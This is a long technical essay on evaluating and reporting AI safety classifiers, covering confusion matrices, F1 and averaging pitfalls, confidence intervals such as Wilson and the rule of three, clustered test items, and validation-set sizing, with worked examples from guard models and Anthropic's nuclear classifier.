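A misses 30 harmful items but raises few false alarms, while B misses only 4 but raises nearly nine times as many false alarms. The two would look equal on a model card that reported only F1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks guard models by average F1 but notes that F1 "does not show where the errors come from", and charts recall and specificity separately.

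An operator can use the counts to decide which classifier suits them. If a miss is c times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors are as bad as 30c + 5 false alarms and B's are as bad as 4c + 44, so B is better whenever c is more than 1.5. At 1% prevalence, a million messages would give A 3,000 misses and 5,500 false alarms, and B 400 misses and 48,400 false alarms. B is then better only if a miss is more than 16.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Their F1 scores would also no longer be equal, at 0.62 for A and 0.28 for B.

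F1 does not depend on the number of true negatives, which are the acceptable items the classifier correctly passes. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Baygin and colleagues demonstrate this with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives. F1 is 0.900 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000, but the classifier has flagged every acceptable item in the first case and only about one in a thousand in the second.

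Some researchers regard F1's omission of true negatives as a strength. *F* (2020), a paper on a variant of the measure, argues that it can be appropriate in fields such as fraud detection, where unflagged legitimate transactions may be very numerous and of little interest. But when a live chatbot's classifier passes an acceptable message, a user gets an answer, and the operator needs to know how many users do not. F1 can be a reasonable headline figure as long as the card also gives the number of true negatives.

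F1 is also a risky guide for setting a threshold. Baygin and colleagues compared five rules for choosing one, in a simulation that penalized a miss 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold with the highest F1 on the tuning data also had the highest F1 on the test data, but it had the largest total penalty of the five, at 473.5 units per 1,000 items. The total was 274.0 for a rule that required a recall of at least 95%.

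### Classifiers with many categories

Llama Guard 3 sorts harmful content into 14 categories, such as hate and privacy violations. A classifier like this has a separate confusion matrix for each category, and developers usually combine them with a micro or macro average. A micro average adds up the counts across categories and calculates the metric once, so common categories dominate. A macro average calculates the metric for each category and then takes the mean, so a category with 10 examples counts as much as one with 200.

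Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 items, 260 of them harmful, each in exactly one of three categories:

| Category | Harmful items | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 200 | 180 | 20 | 20 | 90% | 90% | 0.900 |
| Fraud | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 0.800 |
| Self-harm | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 20% | 100% | 0.333 |
| Micro average | 260 | 222 | 38 | 30 | 85.4% | 88.1% | 0.867 |
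| Macro average | | | | | 63.3% | 90.0% | 0.678 |

Readers can't see from the micro average that the classifier fails to detect self-harm. They may suspect a problem from the macro average, but they can't tell which category is causing it.

The name "macro F1" is also ambiguous. The 0.678 is the mean of the three F1 scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that other researchers average precision and recall and compute F1 from those averages, which gives 0.743 here. They show that the results of the two formulas can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

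A reader can't turn a macro average back into counts. A macro F1 of 0.678 could come from three categories with similar scores, or from two with high scores and one with a very low score. The program *mlscorecheck* (2023) tests whether reported scores are possible by trying every matrix that could have produced them. This works for scores from a single matrix, but the search becomes unmanageable when the scores are averages over several datasets. Averages over benchmarks also hide the counts. Artificial Analysis gives equal weight to three test sets of 5,083, 1,699 and 450 prompts so that the largest does not dominate. This is sensible for a ranking, but it gives a prompt in the smallest set about eleven times the influence of one in the largest.

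One matrix per category solves most of this, but not all. Many operators block a message if the classifier flags it in any category, and the category matrices do not show how well that works. In the invented example, if all 30 false alarms fell on acceptable items, the classifier missed 38 harmful items altogether and recall was 85.4%. But a false alarm for hate may also be a fraud message with the wrong label, which the operator would still block. If as many false alarms as possible were of this kind, only 10 harmful items got through and recall was 96.2%. The false positive rate could be anything from 0 to 4.1%.

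A card should therefore include one matrix for each category and another for the any-category decision. For Llama Guard 3, that would be 15 rows of four numbers. If a classifier assigns exactly one label to each item, a full table of true labels against predicted labels is better because it also shows which categories the classifier confuses. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends such a table for biomedical work because different mistakes can have different consequences. This also applies to moderation if, for example, self-harm messages go to a support team and fraud goes to investigators.

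### Do curves make the matrix redundant?

A confusion matrix describes a classifier at one threshold, while a curve covers all of them. One could argue that a card should publish curves or AUC instead, because the operator should choose the threshold. With a curve, an operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of messages can find the recall at that rate. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) argues that for classifiers in live use this figure matters more than F1 at a single threshold.

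But many operators use the threshold that comes with the model, and they can't tell how the model will perform there from AUC or from a curve on which the threshold isn't marked. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on a mixture of public benchmarks. One called Jev had a higher AUC than both versions of Prompt Guard, yet it missed 64.9% of attacks at its default threshold of 0.5. Both Prompt Guard versions missed more than 90% at their defaults. Sutariya and Petersen found a related problem in a chest X-ray model. The curves for Black and white patients were similar, with no significant difference in AUC, but the same threshold fell at different points on the two curves, so the model's specificity differed between the groups.

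Another weakness of precision-recall curves is that they change with prevalence, the share of items that are positive. Baygin and colleagues kept a classifier's scores the same and reduced prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, a common summary of the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. *From Detection to Decision* attributes its high precision-recall results partly to the high share of attacks in its test set (88.2%).

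Some classifiers have no useful curve to publish. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guard models, left out the area under the precision-recall curve because many commercial moderation services return a decision without a score. Models that generate text can provide a score, and Meta uses the probability of Llama Guard 3's first output word for this. The method works less well for models that reason before they answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold had almost no effect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

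Developers can publish both curves and counts. Each point on the curve of recall against the false positive rate corresponds to a confusion matrix, and anyone who knows the number of harmful and acceptable items can convert one into the other. A developer who has drawn the curve has already counted the errors at every threshold. Publishing those counts in a small table, with the shipped threshold marked, would help operators who keep the default and those who want to change it.

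## Why do small validation sets make recall and precision unstable?

A validation set is a sample. If the developers had collected a different hundred harmful prompts from the same source, the classifier would probably have caught a slightly different number, and the model card would show a different recall. Readers can use the counts in the confusion matrix to estimate how large such differences are likely to be.

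### Recall depends on the harmful items alone

Suppose a classifier would catch 90% of all harmful prompts of some kind, and its developers test it on 100 of them drawn at random. The number it catches follows a binomial distribution, so in about 96% of such draws, the measured recall is between 84% and 95%. With only 20 prompts, the measured recall could easily be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and about one time in eight it would be 100%.

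Recall is calculated only from the harmful items, so the total size of a validation set is a poor guide to how reliable the recall is. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 labelled texts, 300 of which contain what the classifier is meant to detect, so the sample size for recall is 300. The Bielik Guard test set has 4,590 texts, but only about 207 concern crime. If a classifier caught 90% of those, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on crime would run from 85% to 93%.

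That interval comes from a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Write p for the observed recall, n for the number of harmful items and z for 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95% confidence. The ends of the Wilson interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 90 harmful items caught out of 100, z²/2n is 0.0192 and the square root is 0.0316, so the interval is (0.9192 ± 0.0619) / 1.0384, or 0.83 to 0.94. The same observed recall means very different things in sets of different sizes:

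| Harmful items | Caught | Observed recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.70–0.97 |
| 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.79–0.96 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.83–0.94 |
| 500 | 450 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.92 |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.89–0.91 |

With 20 harmful items, the classifier might miss 3% of harmful content or 30%.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), often called the normal or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. For 18 of 20 items caught, it gives a range of 0.77 to 1.03, although recall can't exceed 1. For 20 of 20, it gives 1.00 to 1.00, although a perfect score on 20 items doesn't prove that the classifier never misses anything.

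This happens because the formula uses the observed recall, the p under the square root, to estimate the size of the random error. When a classifier scores close to 100% by luck, the estimated error shrinks too. The Wilson interval avoids this by including only the true recall values that would make the observed result unsurprising.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook confidence interval contains the true value. This rate varies erratically, even in fairly large samples. With 100 items, an interval labelled 95% contains the true recall in 95.2% of samples when that recall is 89.4%, but in only 91.1% when it is 89.3%.

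In one of their examples, the true rate is 0.5%, which could be a classifier's false positive rate. The textbook interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 acceptable items, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop comes entirely from samples with exactly one false positive, which make up about 15% of the total. The upper end of the interval for these samples is just above 0.5% with 591 items and just below it with 592.

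Textbooks often say the formula is safe if at least five successes and five failures are expected. Brown and colleagues show that under this rule the true coverage can still be as low as 87.5%, however large the sample.

Two papers differ on how much this matters for evaluating language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which work well for the large benchmarks the paper mostly discusses. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised evaluations have only tens or hundreds of items. They simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracy. Even at 100 items, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They decline to name a sample size above which the CLT becomes safe to use, because that depends on the case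 and the better methods are just as easy to use.

I think Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument in the case of safety classifiers, because good classifiers have a recall close to 1 and a false positive rate close to 0, where the textbook formula is least reliable.

### Exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The main alternatives give similar answers:

| Method | 18 of 20 caught | 20 of 20 caught | 90 of 100 caught |
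|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.77–1.03 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Wilson | 0.70–0.97 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.83–0.94 |
| Bayesian (Jeffreys) | 0.72–0.98 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.83–0.95 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.68–0.99 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.95 |

The exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly and guarantees at least 95% coverage. This guarantee makes the interval wider, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" for most purposes.

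A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about recall before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys interval uses a standard prior that doesn't strongly favour any particular value. Its end points come from a beta distribution with parameters "caught + ½" and "missed + ½", which any statistics package can compute. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a flat prior, which adds 1 to each count instead and gives nearly the same range as the Wilson interval when the classifier catches 18 of 20 positives. Someone who accepts the prior can say that the true recall has a 95% probability of lying in the 95% interval, an interpretation that many people wrongly apply to ordinary confidence intervals.

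Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples they suggest the Agresti–Coull interval, which for 95% confidence amounts to adding two successes and two failures and then using the textbook formula. The Wilson interval can be unreliable when the true rate is very close to 0 or 1. With 100 harmful items and a true miss rate of about 0.18%, the 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate only about 84% of the time. This is a reason to prefer the exact interval when a developer claims near-perfect performance. Otherwise, Wilson is a sensible default.

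### When a classifier makes no errors

A card may report that a classifier raised no false alarms. If its true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent acceptable items is (1 − f)ⁿ. It falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so the upper 95% confidence limit for f is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

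Addagada's Semalith, for example, raised no false alarms on 208 acceptable prompts. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/208, or 1.4%. Addagada reports 1.8% because the Wilson interval is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% above its upper end. Either figure is defensible if the card names the method. The same reasoning works at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for early medical trials. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

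*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before being reassured that they found none. The equivalent question for a classifier is how difficult the acceptable items were. If a classifier raised no false alarms on 200 requests for recipes, a chemistry company would still know very little about how often the classifier would flag legitimate chemistry requests.

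### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that separates concerning conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The company built it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which supplied a list of warning signs. User conversations were private and some of the government's knowledge was classified, so Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts for the test. The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

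The text of the announcement gives no counts, but we can estimate them. All the errors were missed harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts and got 3.8% of all prompts wrong, so harmful prompts made up 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the set. In a set of 300, that would leave about 80 acceptable prompts.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. The counts have to be whole numbers, which narrows things further. The smallest set of more than 300 that fits both percentages has 12 misses and between 312 and 320 prompts. A set of 316 would look like this:

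| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 0 | 219 |
| Passed | 12 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 231 | 85 | 316 |

The Wilson intervals then show how much the test could establish:

| Metric | Result | Items it depends on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.8% | 231 | 91.1%–97.0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 85 | 0%–4.3% |
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 316 | 93.5%–97.8% |

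If a classifier produces no false positives on 85 negative examples, the 95% upper confidence limit for its false positive rate is about 3/85, or 3.5%, by the rule of three. With twice as many negative examples and still no false positives, the limit would be half that.

A false positive rate of 3.5% would greatly reduce precision in use. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of them. The test results are compatible with no false positives, which would make precision 100%, and with a 3.5% false positive rate, which would add about 350 false alarms and lower precision to 21%.

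Anthropic twice fairly describes the results as coming from "preliminary testing", but 85 prompts are too few to support its suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The same announcement reports that the classifier later flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. Anthropic also acknowledges that the synthetic prompts were clearer examples than real traffic, a difference that confidence intervals do not account for.

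The announcement also describes repeated rounds in which NNSA checked the results and Anthropic refined the classifier. It does not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If Anthropic had already used some of those prompts to improve the classifier, the figures would somewhat overstate its performance.

Percentages without a confusion matrix are also easy to misread. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) carries a correction because it first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations labelled harmful, when they were harmful conversations labelled harmless.

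### Precision has a denominator that nobody can choose

The denominator of precision is the number of items the classifier flags, which developers can't set in advance the way they can decide to collect 100 harmful items. This number varies from one sample to the next and can be very small. The invented classifier with three categories had a precision of 100% for self-harm, but it flagged only two items in that category, and the Wilson interval runs from 34% to 100%.

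When a classifier flags many items, the interval for precision on the validation set may be no wider than the interval for recall. The uncertainty grows when a reader converts precision to the lower prevalence of real traffic. At a threshold of 0.8, the first invented classifier flagged 60 harmful items and 9 acceptable ones, so its precision was 87%, with an interval of 77% to 93%. Nine false alarms among 900 acceptable items give a false positive rate of 1%, with an interval of 0.5% to 1.9%. At a prevalence of 1%, precision would be 38%, with a range of 24% to 53% from the uncertainty in the false positive rate alone.

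The false alarm estimate depends on only nine items. A count of 5 or 14 flagged items out of the 900 should not have surprised the developers either.

### Intervals for F1

F1 is not a simple proportion, so none of these formulas applies to it directly. But *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) describes a method that needs only a calculator. It starts from TP / (TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among all items that are harmful, flagged or both. This share is a proportion, so it has a Wilson interval. If the share is s, F1 is 2s / (1 + s), and applying the same formula to the ends of the Wilson interval gives an interval for F1.

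At a threshold of 0.5, the first invented classifier had 80 true positives, 45 false positives and 20 false negatives. True positives make up 80 of these 145 items, a share of 0.552 with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.470 to 0.630. Converting the share s to F1 with the formula 2s / (1 + s) gives 0.711, with an interval of 0.64 to 0.77. The validation set has 1,000 items, but only these 145 count towards F1 because it ignores true negatives.

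A more common method is the bootstrap, the repeated resampling that Goehausen and Sousa used for Gate. It works well for large sets but can fail badly for small ones, because it can only reuse errors the classifier has already made. Suppose a classifier catches all 10 harmful items in a set and raises no false alarms. Every resample that contains a harmful item then has an F1 of 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. The method of Lam and colleagues gives an interval of 0.84 to 1.00.

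Anglin measured the problem in simulations where 10% of the texts were positive. For sets of 30 to 100 texts, the ordinary bootstrap interval rarely contained the true F1 even 90% of the time, and for sets of 100 to 300, it often contained it less than 95% of the time. Adding one imaginary item to each cell of the confusion matrix before drawing the bootstrap samples almost always fixed this.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow, and they recommend a Bayesian method that takes the same approach. It adds one to each of the four counts, draws a few thousand plausible sets of proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, and computes F1 for each set.

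A small bootstrap sample may also contain no harmful items, which leaves recall undefined. A stratified bootstrap like Gate's avoids this, and Sutariya and Petersen use one for AUC when there are few items.

### Recall at a 1% false positive rate

Some cards, such as the one for Prompt Guard 2, report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. To find this figure, developers lower the threshold until the classifier flags 1% of the acceptable items, then measure recall. The threshold therefore depends on the few acceptable items with the highest scores, or on just one if there are only 100 acceptable items.

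The developers know that the classifier flags exactly 1% of their own acceptable items, but not what it would flag in new ones. If it flags k of n acceptable items and there are no tied scores, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Its middle 95% is:

| Acceptable items | Flagged | Likely true false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03%–3.6% |
| 900 | 9 | 0.5%–1.7% |
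| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8%–1.2% |

Gate's stricter threshold, which let through about 33 false alarms on 3,260 acceptable items, would have a likely range of 0.7% to 1.4%.

Recall changes with the threshold. In the first invented example, it rises from 60% to 80% as the false positive rate rises from 1% to 5%, an average of 5 percentage points of recall for each percentage point of false positive rate. The curve is much steeper below 1%, where recall falls from 60% to zero. A Wilson interval for recall treats the threshold as fixed, so it leaves out the error from choosing the threshold. Developers can include this error by using a bootstrap that chooses the threshold again in each resample.

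### Near-duplicate items

All these methods assume that the items are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption because generating variants is an easy way to add items. Someone may insert 10 harmful requests into the same jailbreak template, or translate one prompt into 10 languages. If the classifier recognises the template, it will probably catch all 10.

In an extreme case, a validation set has 10 templates with 10 variants each, and the classifier catches every variant of nine templates and misses every variant of the tenth. Recall is 90 out of 100, with an ordinary Wilson interval of 0.83 to 0.94. But because variants of the same template all give the same result, there are only 10 separate observations, and the interval for 9 out of 10 is 0.60 to 0.98.

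Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. Each template's difference is its actual number of catches minus the number expected at the average recall. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, divided by the total number of items. In the example, the expected number is 9 per template, so nine templates have a difference of 1 and one has −9. The result is √(9 + 81) / 100, or 0.095. The ordinary standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 0.030, less than a third as large.

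Real evaluations can come close to this. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, and only 1.10 on another reading test.

In most sets, variants of a template are neither completely independent nor complete duplicates. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than the results for other items and 1 if they are always the same. With m variants per template, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size.

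Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated ρ at 0.74 for maths problems generated from templates but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Anglin used about 0.1 in simulations of texts by the same person. Here is what each value would mean for 90 catches out of 100 harmful items from 10 templates:

| Intraclass correlation | Effective sample size | 95% Wilson interval for recall |
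|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.83–0.94 |
| 0.037 | 75 | 0.81–0.95 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 0.79–0.96 |
| 0.74 | 13 | 0.64–0.98 |

None of these values comes from safety classifiers, so they may not apply to a particular set of jailbreaks. Developers can estimate ρ from their own results, and readers can too if the developers publish the template behind each item.

Qiu also tested the effect of ignoring this in an evaluation. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 maths problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

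Clustered methods help, but they need a reasonable number of clusters. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole templates contained the true value only 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's clustered standard errors also gave poor coverage in small simulated evaluations, while a Bayesian model of the clusters did well. Anglin further reduces the effective sample size when there are few clusters, which widens the interval in the last row to about 0.59–0.98. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on similar data, since a set built from very few templates contains little information about how much templates differ.

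### Repeated runs and training seeds

A classifier that writes out its reasoning may give different answers to the same item, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Recall can therefore change between runs on the same validation set. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In one example, Miller assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Two runs per item then cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of items. A good classifier would benefit less, because it gives the same correct answer to most items every time.

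Miller advises against making the model less random just to get a steadier score, since this changes the model being tested. If operators will run the classifier with some randomness, its developers should test it that way.

Training also involves chance. It starts from a random seed, a number that determines, among other things, the order of the training examples. A different seed produces a slightly different classifier, whose recall may be higher or lower. Qiu cites Madaan and colleagues (2024), who measured this kind of variation for language models.

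Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. An operator who downloads a classifier gets one fixed set of weights, so an interval based on the validation items is the right one for that model. But if developers claim that a new training method improves recall, they need to train several models with different seeds and report how much the results vary, because more validation items would not tell them whether the next training run would do as well.

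## How large should a validation set be?

The right size depends on what the developers want to claim in the model card, and they can calculate it before collecting any data. They need separate calculations for harmful and acceptable items, because recall depends only on the harmful items and the false positive rate only on the acceptable ones.

### Harmful items

The textbook interval for recall extends a distance d = z × √(R(1 − R)/n) on either side of the estimate, where R is recall, n is the number of harmful items and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

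n = z² × R(1 − R) / d².

For an expected recall of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138. For a margin of 0.03, n is about 384.

| Expected recall | ±0.05 | ±0.03 | ±0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 384 | 1,067 | 2,401 |
| 0.80 | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 0.90 | 138 | 384 | 864 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 203 | 456 |

These are the numbers of harmful items needed for each claim. If a card gives recall for each of 14 categories, as a card for Llama Guard 3 might, a margin of 0.05 around a recall of 0.90 requires 138 harmful items per category, or 1,932 in total.

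Developers have to guess the recall in advance. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking this guess from the model's original publication and aiming for an interval no wider than 0.1, which corresponds to the ±0.05 column. For a new version of a classifier, the previous version's recall is a natural guess. A lower guess is safer, since recall closer to 50% needs more items.

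The formula is unreliable near 100%, for the same reason as the textbook interval. In one example, Whittle and colleagues expect a recall of 98.8% and calculate that 19 positive cases are enough for ±0.05. But if a model caught all 19, the Wilson interval would run from 83% to 100%. Developers who expect a recall above about 95% should try different sizes in the Wilson formula instead.

The same formula applies to precision, with n as the number of flagged items. The first invented classifier had a precision of 64% and flagged 12.5% of its validation set. A margin of 0.05 requires about 354 flagged items, so the set would need about 2,830 items instead of 1,000.

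### Acceptable items

To show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%, a developer can use the rule of three, which requires 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, acceptable items without a single false alarm. A classifier with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass this test only 22% of the time. A plan that allows two false alarms would raise that to 39% but needs about 6,300 items. Developers have to fix the plan beforehand, because the 95% confidence no longer holds if they keep adding items until the result looks good enough.

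Estimating a false alarm rate takes far more items than showing that it is low. For a rate of 0.1% and a margin of error a quarter of that size, n is 3.84 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.00025², or about 61,400 items, on which the classifier would raise about 61 false alarms. A rate of 1% needs only about 6,100 items for the same relative margin, and would again produce about 61 false alarms, because the relative error of a small rate depends almost entirely on the number of false alarms counted.

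Hardly any of the 61,400 acceptable messages need a label if they come from real traffic. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them. It would flag about 620 of 62,000 random messages, and people would only have to read those to count the false alarms. The number of acceptable messages, which is the denominator of the false alarm rate, is close to 62,000 whether the true prevalence is 0.5% or 2%.

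### Medicine's rule of 100

Researchers who validate medical prediction models faced the same problem earlier and first settled on a rule of thumb. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) drew repeated samples from a large dataset to see how sample size affected the measured performance of six published models. They recommended at least 100 events (patients who had the outcome) and ideally 200 or more. The rule became 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for checking predicted probabilities in detail.

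Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, call rules of thumb such as 100 events a starting point but advise against relying on them, because precision also depends on the model and the setting. They choose an acceptable confidence interval width for each measure, calculate the sample size each requires, and take the largest. For a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, they needed 347 patients to estimate the AUC and 949, including 408 events, to check whether predicted risks matched observed ones. The rule of 100 events would have given 233 patients. In simulations with 233 patients, the observed risk for patients with the same predicted risk typically varied by 20 to 25 percentage points between samples, compared with 5 to 15 points when the samples had 949 patients. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021),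 in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, also found sample sizes based on simulation more reliable than rules of thumb.

The rule suits safety classifiers even less well. With 100 harmful items and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which may be good enough for a first release. But 100 acceptable items with no false alarms are compatible with a false positive rate of 3%, which would make most flags wrong at 1% prevalence. In the covid-19 example, 43% of patients deteriorated, so events and non-events were about equally common. In chatbot traffic, acceptable messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, so the validation set should contain many more acceptable messages.

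### The cost of random traffic

A random sample of real traffic is the most direct basis for a claim about that traffic, but it contains few harmful items. At 1% prevalence, finding 384 harmful items requires labelling about 38,400 messages. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) reports that annotators labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, one person would need 64 hours to label 38,400 messages, or 640 hours to find the same number of harmful items at 0.1% prevalence. Long chatbot conversations would take longer to read, and most developers want more than one person to label each item.

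### Enriched samples

The simplest remedy is to add harmful items from other sources, such as user reports, public benchmarks or red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Recall doesn't depend on prevalence, so the added items don't distort it as long as they resemble the harmful items in traffic.

The harmful messages in a validation set often don't represent all the harmful messages a classifier will encounter. If the developers collect them from the classifier's own flags, its recall on them is 100% by construction. If they rely on user reports, they miss harm that both parties to a conversation wanted. The sample size formula doesn't account for either problem, and a larger set collected the same way narrows the confidence interval without correcting the bias.

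Enrichment always changes precision and F1 because both depend on prevalence. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for deciding whether two company names belong to the same group, has parts in which 97.3%, 10.2% and 16.9% of pairs are positive. It therefore reports recall for each part but precision only for the whole benchmark. Every table also includes the score of a trivial classifier that always gives the more common answer. A safety classifier's model card based on an enriched set could do the same.

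### Sampling by score

Stratified sampling lets developers concentrate labelling where it is most useful while still producing estimates that reflect real traffic. They score a large amount of traffic, divide it into bands by score and label a random sample from each band. They then estimate the total number of harmful items by multiplying the share of harmful items in each sample by the size of its band and adding up the results.

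Here is how this might work for the first invented classifier on a million messages, 1% of them harmful, with 500 labels per band:

| Score | Messages | Truly harmful | Harmful among 500 labelled | Messages each label stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 15,900 | 6,000 | 189 | 32 | 6,010 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 41,600 | 2,000 | 24 | 83 | 1,997 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 100,200 | 1,200 | 6 | 200 | 1,202 |
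| Below 0.3 | 842,300 | 800 | 0 | 1,685 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the estimated recall is (6,010 + 1,997) / 9,209, or 87%. The true recall is 80%. If the annotators had found one harmful message in the lowest band, it would have counted as 1,685 messages and the estimate would have been 74%. With two, it would have been 64%. The method is unbiased, but a single label can move the result by 13 points. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in estimates of how often language models fail. When the sample covered the failures poorly, reweighted estimates were far below the true count, or far above it if the sample happened to include one rare failure.

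The standard error of recall depends heavily on how the labels are divided between bands. With 500 labels per band, it is about 10 points in this example, slightly worse than the 9 points from labelling 2,000 random messages. With nearly 1,300 of the labels in the lowest band, the standard error falls to about 7 points. That band has few harmful messages, but it is so large that it contributes most of the uncertainty.

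The best way to divide labels between bands isn't known beforehand, so Wei and colleagues label a pilot sample of 50 items in each of eight bands and use the results to allocate the remaining labels. They tested this on news comments that a keyword filter had let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. To estimate that share to within a fifth of its value, random sampling needed 2,247 labels and their method needed about 940. The resulting estimate put the filter's recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. However, the model that sorted the comments into bands was trained on a balanced selection from 100,000 labelled comments, and developers who don't already have a good model would have to count that labelling too. A much simpler word-based model still reduced the number of labels needed to about 1,240.

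Sampling equal numbers from each score band can work well when the classifier separates the two classes clearly. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested a model that finds paragraphs about wages, most of which score above 0.9. Across 1,000 simulated evaluations, drawing 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands instead of sampling at random reduced the spread of estimated recall from 0.034 to 0.014 and the spread of estimated precision from 0.045 to 0.036.

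Estimating precision alone requires sorting only the flagged items into score bands. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) looks for people who appear in both the training and test data of face recognition systems. It checked 10 flagged matches in each of six bands and another 20 in each of the two bands nearest the threshold, where most mistakes were expected. The reviewers did not see the scores, which could have influenced their labels.

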